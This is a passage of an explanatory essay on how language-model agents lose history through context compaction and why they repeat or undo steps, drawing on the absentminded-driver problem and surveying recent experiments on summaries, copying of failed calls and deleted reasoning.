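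Every model has a context window, a hard limit on how many tokens (words or parts of words) it can take in at once. Models also reason less well as their input grows, so programs often shorten the record well before the limit. They could summarize the full transcript afresh for every query, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes each time. Agents therefore keep the shortened record and start the next shortening from it.

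### Histories that yield the same context

Let C(h) be the context that the program builds from history h. Histories that share a context form one information set, since the model cannot recover the difference between them from the context, as Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KVMEM*. (A model may summarize the same transcript differently on different occasions. To keep C a function, one can count the wording of the summary as a chance event in the history.)

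An agent is absentminded only if it sees the same context twice in one run. This can't happen while the record only grows, because each context is longer than the last. But suppose the program sends the model only the fixed instructions and the last ten messages. If the agent keeps retrying a command and getting the same error, then from the fifth failure on, every context is identical, and the agent can no longer tell how many times it has tried.

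The strict definition of absentmindedness is too narrow to be useful for agents that rely on summaries. Two summaries of a few hundred words will almost never match exactly, so such an agent would hardly ever count as absentminded. But being able to tell two moments apart doesn't always help. If the driver found a random number of moths on his windscreen at each exit, he could tell the two moments apart but would learn nothing about which exit he was at. At most, he could use the number of moths to randomize his choice. Differences in a summary's wording also don't help the agent if they have nothing to do with whether it has done the step.

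### What each method removes

| Method | What the model no longer receives | What the agent forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping old messages | Old acts and their results | Events and its own acts; it may become absentminded |
| Blanking tool results | What old acts returned | Events, but not its acts |
| Summarizing | Whatever the summary leaves out | Any of these, depending on the summary |
| Starting a new session | Everything except the instructions | Events and acts; absentminded if sessions start alike |
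| Removing earlier reasoning | Why it acted | Reasons, but not its acts |

Dropping the oldest messages takes little computation and is predictable. But Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) argue in *Beyond Compaction* that a message's age is a poor guide to its importance, since the program may drop the step that defined a variable the agent is still using.

Blanking old tool results removes less of the agent's history. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, once the input passes 100,000 tokens, the service by default clears the oldest tool results, leaves a placeholder for each and keeps the three most recent. The tool calls stay visible, so the agent knows that it ran a search and what it searched for, but not what it found, much like the agent that remembers choosing l but not whether chance picked L or R. If it still needs the answer, running the search again may be its best policy.

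Summarizing is the most common method in coding agents. In its standard instructions for a summary, Anthropic asks the model to include completed work, decisions and the reasons for them, and approaches that failed, and to lean toward including anything that would prevent duplicate work. A summary that followed these instructions would protect the agent against most of the forgetting discussed so far, but the model has to predict what will matter later. It may also invent things, as Semenov and Dorofeev warn. If it invents a patch, some histories in the decision tree in which nobody applied a patch share an information set with histories in which somebody did, because the summary lists a patch in both. The agent should trust such a summary only to the extent that these errors are rare.

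The timing of a summary can also make an agent repeat a step. If Anthropic's client software summarizes the conversation while a tool request is still waiting for its result, it deletes the request first, and the model makes the request again if it still needs the tool. This is safe only if nothing has carried out the original request.

A new session comes closest to the driver's situation. If a scheduler starts an agent every hour with the same instructions, every session begins with an identical context unless the program adds the date or a record of earlier sessions.

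### Earlier reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Services used to discard much of this text when the user sent the next message, leaving a record of the model's actions but not its reasons. With the newest models, they mostly keep it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus models from 4.5, Sonnet models from 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and all Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from every earlier turn by default. Older ones keep it only for the turn in progress. A turn runs from a user's message to the model's final reply and can include many tool calls, so even the older models keep their reasoning through one long task.

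Other developers have also begun to keep more reasoning between turns. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still said that reasoning was discarded between turns, though it told developers to keep it during a run of tool calls. By August, OpenAI had documented a setting that includes reasoning from earlier turns. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists the setting as available only for GPT-5.6 and newer. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* says that if a V4 model used a tool, developers must send its reasoning back in all later turns. If the model didn't use a tool, the service ignores the reasoning, so the model loses its reasons for that answer.

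Reasons can still disappear when a conversation moves between models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so it continues without that reasoning. The switch may be automatic, for example when one model refuses a request and another takes over. The new model is then like Welch and Hirshleifer's new manager, who knows the firm's past decisions but not the evidence for them.

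Compaction can also remove reasons. When Semenov and Dorofeev's method shortens an exploratory stretch of work, it removes the reasoning first, because later actions already reflect its conclusions. But like the buyer's file that records only "A", those actions don't show how strong the evidence was. OpenAI's compaction service carries some earlier reasoning forward in an encrypted item that people can't read, so an outside observer can't check which reasons survived.

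### Memory outside the context

An agent with a shortened context is not necessarily absentminded, because many of its actions leave traces. A patch stays in the file even if the record of writing it is no longer in the context, and the agent can read the file with one tool call. In Semenov and Dorofeev's system, the agent labels each stretch of work as exploring or acting, and the program drops the acting parts first because the agent can check their effects in the environment.

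An agent that has lost its history can usually find its past edits by looking at the files. It can't find a message sent through a tool that keeps no log, or a failed attempt that changed nothing. In one reported session, an agent completed 89 tasks over 80 million tokens as accurately as separate sessions did. This is good evidence that the leftovers of old tasks did no harm, but weak evidence about memory, because the separate sessions remembered nothing of earlier tasks either.

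The agent can also leave traces on purpose. Anthropic's service can warn the model before it removes old results, so that the model can save what it needs in files. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, offers a similar memory tool in Inspect, its software for testing models. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) argues that shortening does the most damage when the program chooses what to keep before it knows the question and can't get the rest back. Files remove the second problem by letting the agent retrieve what it saved.

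An agent can search its stored history to check whether it has already done a step. Finding a record confirms that it has, but finding nothing could mean either that the agent never did the step or that the search missed the record. A complete log with one entry per step avoids this ambiguity.

### How much a short context can hold

In August 2026, Tirmazi and colleagues published a theory that treats a single compaction as a game. In the *Context Selection Game*, the record consists of separate items. The player chooses which items to keep within a size limit, then sees a question and must answer it from those items. In the *Context Generation Game*, the player may write any message that fits the limit, as a summarizer does.

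They prove that the generation game is equivalent to one-way communication, a problem that computer scientists have studied for decades. In that problem, one person holds the record, another holds the question, and the first may send the second a single message. The shortest message that achieves a given error rate is exactly as long as the smallest context that achieves it, because both problems use the same two functions, one that turns the record into a message and one that turns the message and question into an answer. The sender is the agent before compaction and the receiver is the agent afterwards, like two members of Isbell's organization who may exchange one memo.

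Known lower limits on the message therefore apply to every summarizer, however capable. Known upper limits are less useful because they show that a good encoding exists, but not that a language model can write or read it. The theorem also covers only one compaction, and only questions chosen without seeing the summary.

An agent can need much less room to write a new message than to keep selected items from its history. Suppose there are 1,024 possible steps and the agent must be able to list which ones it has done. If it writes a checklist with one bit per step, it needs 1,024 bits. If it can only keep the names of completed steps, at 10 bits each, it needs room for up to 1,024 names, or 10,240 bits.

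To tell whether it has already taken a step, an agent must check whether that step is in the set of steps it has taken. The answer is a single bit, but the agent doesn't know in advance which step it will need to check. If that could be any of a vast number of steps, the agent needs a context almost as long as the full list of steps taken to always answer correctly. If a few errors are acceptable, the context can be much shorter.

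A *Bloom filter* does this with a row of bits that all start at 0. To record a step, a program uses, say, seven fixed formulas to turn the step's name into seven positions in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To check a step, it computes the same positions. If any of them holds a 0, the step isn't in the record. If all hold a 1, the step probably is, although other steps may have set those bits. With 10 bits per item, the filter wrongly reports "done" with probability

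e^(−10 · (ln 2)²) ≈ 0.8%,

and it never forgets a recorded step. For 15,000 items it takes 150,000 bits, or about 19 kilobytes. No method with the same guarantees could use less than about 13.

An agent that acts unless the filter returns "done" never repeats a step and wrongly skips it 0.8% of the time. If doing the step once is worth 1, the agent's expected value is about 0.992, however harmful a repeat would be. The agent without memory in the double-dose example could expect only 0.25. But the filter doesn't record why the agent acted or whether someone has undone the step since.

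### Fifteen thousand web addresses

Tirmazi and colleagues tested how close a real service comes to this. They put a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's compaction service shorten the context. In the compaction instructions, they stated that the only questions to follow would be whether a given address was on the list. In each of three runs, they then asked this question for 200 addresses, half of which were on the list.

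| Method | New items judged old | Recorded items judged new | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction, run 1 | 4% | 97% | 50.5% |
| Compaction, run 2 | 28% | 79% | 53.5% |
| Compaction, run 3 | 48% | 63% | 55.5% |
| Full list in context | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Bloom filter as small as the summaries | 63% | 0% | 32% |
| Bloom filter, 10 bits per item | 0.8% | 0% | 0.4% |

Guessing would give an error of 50%. The summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list (fake PayPal pages, malware links, Canadian hockey) but kept almost nothing about individual addresses. They were under 2 kilobytes, which is less than one bit per address. No method could have got the error below about 26% at that size, so the summaries' brevity explains only part of the failure.

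If the items were steps in a task, runs with similar total errors would lead to quite different behavior. An agent with the first run's error rates would redo nearly every step it had finished. One with the third run's error rates would redo 63% of its finished steps and skip 48% of the new ones.

The service didn't find a compact encoding even when told what the questions would be. A coding task with a few dozen steps is much easier to summarize than 15,000 arbitrary strings, because the summary can list the steps, so the result doesn't show that agents forget half of what they do. An agent with a disk also doesn't need a Bloom filter for a job this size, since the full list takes 910 kilobytes and an ordinary program can search it without error. A filter would save space inside the context, where space matters, but Tirmazi and colleagues leave open whether a model could reliably decode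 one there.

### How often compaction happens

SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* examines 8,058 real sessions with Claude and Codex. It counts a compaction when the input falls by at least 64,000 tokens from near the session's peak and doesn't quickly recover. By this measure, 8.8% of sessions had at least one compaction (4.4% of Claude sessions and 17.4% of Codex sessions). The gap may reflect longer tasks or different settings as much as the products themselves.

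Most sessions therefore never lose a large part of their record, though the count excludes smaller losses, such as a few blanked tool results. Sessions that compact at all do so 3.5 times on average, and about 1% of those Codex sessions compact 37 times or more. In 79% of cases, compaction happened while the agent was working through tool calls rather than just after a user message, so the user may not have been there to correct it.

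Each new summary draws on the previous one, so losses accumulate with repeated compaction. If each compaction had a 95% chance (an invented figure) of preserving a given fact, the fact would survive four compactions 81% of the time, but 37 compactions only 15% of the time.

### How well the driver's assumptions fit

The driver has the same probability of continuing at both exits and makes a separate random choice at each. A language-model agent behaves in much the same way. The model's weights stay fixed during a run, so the same context gives the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences between computers. The program samples each reply separately, so two visits to the same context can lead to different acts. If the model reasons before it acts, the program samples the reasoning too, and the probability of an act is an average over all the reasoning the model might have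 written first.

It is harder to make such an agent act with a chosen probability. Temperature is the obvious control, but the newest Claude models reject any non-default setting, and DeepSeek's models ignore it when reasoning. By default, those Claude models also exclude the least likely tokens, which together account for up to about 1% of the total probability, so an action that depends on one rare token may never happen. A developer who wants the agent to act a quarter of the time has to rely on instructions or have a separate program draw a random number. The model's own probabilities may also be unavailable to it, whereas the driver needs his to work out which exit he is probably at.

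Training and the developer's instructions play the role of the driver's planning in the bar, because they fix the policy before the agent first acts. That policy may not be the best one, partly because training uses gradient methods, which can stop at a policy that is stable but not optimal. A model trained only on tasks short enough to fit in its context has also had no chance to learn how far to trust a summary.

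The driver also knows that he will forget. A model that finds placeholders or a summary in its context can infer that something is missing. If the program drops old messages without leaving a marker, the model may have no such clue, which would make it more like Fudenberg and colleagues' agents, who do not account for what they have forgotten.

The assumption that the agent has no outside record fits language-model agents worst, since most coding agents can read files and check the results of their work. The driver's problem fits best when an agent starts afresh each time and its acts leave no trace it can find. Suppose such an agent runs hourly and has two sessions in which to send one reminder. Its tool keeps no log, and a second reminder would cancel the value of the first. The agent should toss a coin in each session, like the agent that can't see its lamp. If the developer adds a log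 and the agent checks it, the agent can send exactly one reminder every time.

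## Whether lost history explains repeated and undone steps in language-model agents

An agent may send a reminder twice because it has lost the record of the first one. But language-model agents also repeat and undo steps that are still recorded in their context, so lost history can't be the only cause.

Where forgetting is the cause, repeating or undoing the step may be the best that the agent can do without the record.

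Unlike repetition caused by forgetting, copying requires a record of the earlier step. A language model is trained to continue text, so it can easily repeat a command that is already in its context, even if the line after that command shows an error.

The agent may also have no settled policy or preference. Even when it has all the facts, it may keep a working program on one occasion and rewrite it on another. If so, anyone who keeps asking it for revisions will eventually see it replace good work with bad.

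An experimenter can test whether lost history causes an agent's repeats by restoring the missing text. Repeats should become less common if the agent had forgotten its earlier steps, become more common if it copies the steps it sees, and stay about the same if its policy is unsettled.

### Continuing from one moment with two records

Comparing whole runs is a poor test because an agent may shorten its context several times in a run, and two runs can differ by chance even if they start from identical contexts. Two studies from overlapping teams at the University of Virginia and Nokia therefore examined single moments within runs. They are *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) and *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, September 2026). Both used AppWorld,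 a benchmark in which an agent runs errands by sending commands to simulated apps. The apps keep their state, so an agent that has lost an answer can usually ask for it again.

The experimenters restore the apps to their state at the moment when the program replaced a long context with a summary. They then let the model continue several times from the original context and several times from the summary. The apps, tools and model are the same in both conditions, so any difference in the results beyond chance comes from the change of context.

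In August, the team did this with MiniMax-M3 at 590 moments, with 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each. Right after a summary, the model's first action produced an error about 11 percentage points more often. Exact repeats of earlier calls rose by only 3 points on the first action and by more on the second. This fits an agent that acts on a wrong idea of where it is, gets an error, and goes back to check.

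The September study ran each continuation to the end of the task, nine times per condition, at 197 moments. The summary made the rest of the run longer at 151 of them, compared with about half expected by chance. Only 12 summaries added more than five steps, and only 11 cut the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Whether a run succeeded was a poor guide to whether its summary had lowered that chance. In failed runs, 43 of 67 summaries had left it unchanged, while 27 summaries in successful runs had lowered it.

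These experiments show that replacing the context causes errors and repeated steps. It is less clear whether missing information is the cause, because a summary also changes the form of the record and may misstate it. Min and colleagues say they couldn't fully separate the effects of omitted facts, inaccurate accounts of progress, and poor use of the information the summary kept.

Another of their tests suggests that missing information is not the whole explanation. They took the last decision before the agent ended a task and sampled its next action under three records. The agent stopped in 45% of samples with a 2,000-token summary, 67% with the full history, and 77% with only the most recent turns, word for word. It was therefore better at recognizing that it had finished when it had lost its older turns than when it had a summary of everything.

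### How much of the loss the size limit forces

Both studies then rewrote the summarizer's instructions but kept the same models and size limit (about 4,000 tokens). Each cell in the table gives the average success rate on 168 new tasks, followed by the share of tasks that the agent solved in every run.

| Model and runs per task | Full history | Standard summary | Revised summary |
|---|---|---|---|
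| MiniMax-M3, 2 runs | 85.7% / 77.4% | 71.4% / 59.5% | 77.1% / 67.3% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, 2 runs | 82.7% / 73.8% | 46.1% / 33.3% | 84.5% / 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 3 runs | 84.1% / 78.6% | 78.6% / 68.5% | 84.7% / 79.8% |

For MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the standard summary lowered the second figure more than the first. With that summary, the models could still complete many tasks, but not reliably.

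With the revised summary, two of the three agents did as well as with their full history, so their losses under the standard summary came from a poor choice of what to keep, not from the size limit. The revised summary restored GPT-5.6 Luna's success but hardly reduced its extra steps. The agent averaged 12.1 steps with the full history, 17.0 with the standard summary and 16.6 with the revised one.

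Part of the improvement may come from hints rather than memory. The revised instructions from the August study, which produced the first two rows, include advice about AppWorld itself, such as which app lists the user's relatives. A summary that follows those instructions can give the agent this advice as well as a record of its history. The 4,000-token limit is also far below the size at which coding agents normally shorten their context, so these rates shouldn't be assumed to hold in ordinary use.

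### Looking again for what is gone

The AppWorld studies count any exact repeat of an earlier call, and many such calls only look something up. An agent that has lost an answer and can easily get it back should look it up again, so these repeats aren't necessarily mistakes.

A larger study of coding agents supports this reading. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) ran two agents 9,400 times on 100 real software problems while deleting parts of the record. They varied how much they deleted and whether it was the model's reasoning, the output of its tools or both. They counted a file read as a repeat if at least 80% of its lines had already appeared in an earlier read.

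If the program waited two turns before deleting tool output, the number of solved problems fell significantly in only 5 of 42 comparisons. But deleting tool output made agents reread files up to 7.5 times as often. They mostly reread what the program had deleted, as one would expect if they noticed the gap and filled it. Copying would not explain this, because the text they would have copied had been deleted.

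Deleting immediately did more harm. Across all the kinds of deletion, the number of solved problems fell significantly in 19 of 42 comparisons, and deleting tool output raised rereading to as much as 10.6 times the normal rate. However, an agent that loses tool output this way hasn't strictly forgotten it, because it never saw the output, just as the card player never knew the opponent's hand.

A smaller experiment, in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), removed a single fact from an agent's history. When the agent could still see an error message, it went straight to editing the code. When the experimenters hid the message, the agent ran another command and got the same error again, which gave it back the information it had lost.

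### When the record prompts the repeat

The best evidence for copying comes from small models. *Feedback That Backfires*, published in August 2026, tests six of them, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). The experiment takes a point in a simulated office task and a call that will fail there, for example because a date has the wrong format. It then measures how likely each model is to write that exact call, before and after the record shows the call and its error message.

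After a call failed, its share of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. If the models had always picked the most likely text, they would have written that call word for word in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

To test whether the models were misreading the error, the experiment replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been received. The call's presence in the record accounted for 83% of the effect, and reporting that it had failed added little. Rewording the error or telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not clearly change the probability of a repeat. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, and a bare note that an attempt had failed removed at least as much.

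In the paper's test of a model with 0.5 billion parameters acting freely on 24 tasks, deleting the failed attempt raised exact repeats from 31% of failed actions to 80%, even though the model could no longer see the failed call and copy it. Deletion restored the context that had produced the error, and a deterministic agent makes the same choice in the same context. Copying was therefore only one cause of this model's repeats.

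The description tells the agent that something has already failed without giving it a string to copy. With it, the repeat rate was 16% rather than 31%, although on 24 tasks the difference could be chance. A filter that prevented the model from writing a failed call again lowered the rate to 8%. Neither change helped the agent solve more tasks. It solved 42% with the ordinary record and with the filter, and 33% with the description.

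The paper tested models much smaller than frontier models, so its results may not apply to them. Within each family, the larger model copied less. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and the paper warns against relying on it. The paper shows that copying can cause loops, but not how often it does so in the agents that most people use.

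### When a shorter record beats the full one

Old text can also hurt somewhat larger models. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that chooses which earlier messages to show the model. The method keeps a graph of the messages the model paid attention to and the earlier ones they depended on. For each new request, it selects the messages that seem relevant, and it always keeps what the user said and the latest edit to each file.

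On coding problems in which the user reveals the requirements bit by bit, Qwen3-Coder (30 billion parameters) solved 65.6% with the full history and 85.4% with the selected messages. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 26.4% and 67.6%. It is hard to explain by forgetting why these agents did better with less history.

Choosing the right history to keep accounted for only part of the improvement. When the experimenters kept a random selection of roughly a tenth of the history, Qwen3-Coder still solved 75.2%, so about half of its gain came from having less old text. With the full history, the model may have copied from answers it wrote before it knew all the requirements, or the extra text may simply have distracted it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't vary the wording of old answers while keeping their content, as *Feedback That Backfires* did for failed calls.

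On longer coding tasks with real files, the selected record improved the score by much less, from 24.4 to 28.5 for Qwen3-Coder and from 8.2 to 9.0 for gpt-oss. For Qwen3-Coder, an ordinary summary did as well as the selected record on these tasks.

Yang and colleagues also describe what happened when their method didn't protect certain messages. In one session, the method dropped the record of an edit the agent had just made but kept the agent's older analysis of the code. The agent reread the file, found code it didn't remember writing, and concluded that the issue had "already been fixed". It repeated this until the session ended. In another session, the method dropped the task, and the agent invented a different problem, spent about twenty steps looking for files that didn't exist, and made an unrelated edit. Both agents could have recovered the lost information from the workspace, but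 nothing in their context indicated that anything was missing.

### Spoiling correct work

The case for blaming an unsettled policy rather than lost history is strongest when an agent ruins good work despite having accurate information about it. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, had the model Qwen2.5-7B revise 30 short programs three times each, whether or not they still needed it. With accurate test reports on the current version, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two. By the end, 16% of runs had produced a correct program and then broken it.

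A follow-up experiment makes this look less like indecision. For each of 27 tasks, the experimenters gave the model a correct program and asked for one revision, saying that it could return the program unchanged. They repeated this five times with each kind of report. The table shows how many times out of 135 each model broke a correct program.

| What the model received with a correct program | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
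|---|---|---|
| Accurate, detailed test report | 5 | 4 |
| Accurate pass or fail only | 0 | 4 |
| A note that no report was available | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text of the same length as a report | 2 | 17 |
| Old report of failures, presented as current | 12 | 34 |

All five programs counted as spoiled by the smaller model when it had a detailed report came from one task, in which the model replied that it was done and supplied no code. The experimenters' software counted this reply as a broken program, although it in effect left the program unchanged. Some of the drop in the longer runs may have the same cause.

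The 34 programs in the last row don't show an unsettled policy either. The model had good reason to think its program was failing, because the report described a failure. In one task, the smaller model received a report on an earlier version of a cipher program, which had shifted letters by 12 places. The current version correctly shifted them by 4, but the model changed it back to 12 all five times because it had false information about which version the report described.

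The rows without test results are better evidence for an unsettled policy. Given neutral text, the larger model changed 78% of the correct programs and broke 13%, although it had no evidence that any of them were wrong. Even when a detailed report said the program had passed, it changed 47%, mostly harmlessly.

But some spoiled programs are part of the best policy. Without a test result, the larger model repaired 126 of 135 wrong programs and spoiled 10 of 135 correct ones. If the program is correct with probability q, a revision changes the chance of ending up with a correct one by

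(1 − q) · 126/135 − q · 10/135,

which is positive as long as q is below 126/136, or about 93%. An agent that is 90% sure of its program and can't test it should therefore revise it, and will sometimes ruin it. If it can run the tests, it should keep a version that passes.

The AppWorld results also show how much an agent's outcomes vary even when it has its full history. In that condition, MiniMax-M3 solved 94.0% of tasks in at least one of two runs but only 77.4% in both, so the outcome differed between runs on 16.6% of tasks. With the standard summary it differed on 23.8%, so most of the inconsistency was present without any compression. These differences are evidence of random variation in what the agent does, not of a cycle in its preferences.

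### Having the facts without working them out

An agent can also have all the facts and the right goal, yet still act on a mistaken idea of the current state. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had agents archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a background event switched a file's lock, and the notice identified the file but not its new state. The full list of events stayed in the context, so the agent could always work out whether a file was locked.

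When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning first, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file were aimed at a locked one. When it reasoned before each step, the rate was about 2%, even if the program deleted that reasoning before the next step. The event history was the same in both cases, so the agent made these errors because it hadn't worked out what the history implied, not because it had forgotten it.

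Old notes could make this worse. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then an event locked it. Without reasoning, the agent moved the file in 31 cases when it could see its notes and in 10 when it couldn't. With reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases when it could see them. Numbering the events and telling the agent that each was separate halved its errors, so some of them came from confusing one event with another.

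### Keeping or deleting earlier reasoning

An agent that keeps a record of its actions but loses the reasoning behind them should sometimes reverse good decisions, like the buyer whose file says only "A". Comparisons of agents with and without their earlier reasoning give mixed results on how much this loss matters.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found that deleting reasoning usually made no difference to how many problems the agents solved. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping it improved the performance of two Qwen3 models by about 3 to 5% on a test of multi-turn tool use. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports consistent gains from keeping reasoning, which were particularly large in deep search and software engineering.

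The effect of deleting an agent's reasoning may depend on whether the reasoning contains anything the agent can't find elsewhere. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, an agent with all its reasoning scored 0.872 on following the task's rules, and deleting all of it lowered the score to 0.675. Keeping only the latest piece restored the score to 0.872. Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, deleting later reasoning made no difference, since the code held what the agent needed. Deleting reasoning can lose more information in longer tasks. When Mouseli and Moayedi doubled the length of their file task, keeping earlier reasoning lowered the error rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, though it had made almost no difference in the shorter version.

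This doesn't explain why MiniMax-M2 gained so much in software engineering, where files also hold the results of past work. Its developers built it to carry its reasoning forward, so it may depend on its earlier reasoning more than other models do. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) also attributes the harm from deleting reasoning to the model, based on measurements under three conditions.

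This evidence supports the view that agents at least sometimes use their earlier reasons. It is weak evidence about reversals, because a task score doesn't show whether the agent failed by undoing an earlier decision or in some other way.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

In most of these experiments, deleting or restoring a failed call changes both the information that it failed and the string that the model might copy. A better experiment would vary the two separately. The experimenter would restore the environment to its state just before a possible repeat, then let the agent continue many times from each of four contexts: the shortened one, the full verbatim record, a record of equal length that paraphrases the agent's past actions, and the shortened context padded with unrelated text.

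| Cause | Shortened context | Full record, word for word | Same facts, other words | Shortened context plus unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Many repeats | Few | Few | Many |
| Copying | Few | Many | Few | Few |
| Trouble with long inputs | Few | Many | Many | Many |
| Unsettled policy | Same rate | Same rate | Same rate | Same rate |

*Feedback That Backfires* tested something close to the first three conditions, but only on small models. The AppWorld studies compared shortened and full contexts on large models. An agent with several of these problems would show a mixture of the patterns, as the 0.5-billion-parameter model did.

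The experimenter should choose the moments before knowing what the agent did there. If they include only moments at which it repeated itself, some of those repeats will have happened by chance, and the agent will repeat itself less often on a second try, whatever context it is given. The experimenter should also run the agent at its usual temperature, because greedy decoding turns a mild tendency to repeat into a certainty. They should count repeats that only look something up separately from those that change something, since rereading a file is often sensible and sending a payment twice is not.

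The experimenter can test undone steps in the same way as the scheduling assistant, by restoring the record with and without the agent's reasons and then asking the agent to choose directly between the old version and the new one. An agent that consistently chooses the new version but still goes back to the old one during a task has a poor policy. If its choices vary, it may have no settled preference between the two.
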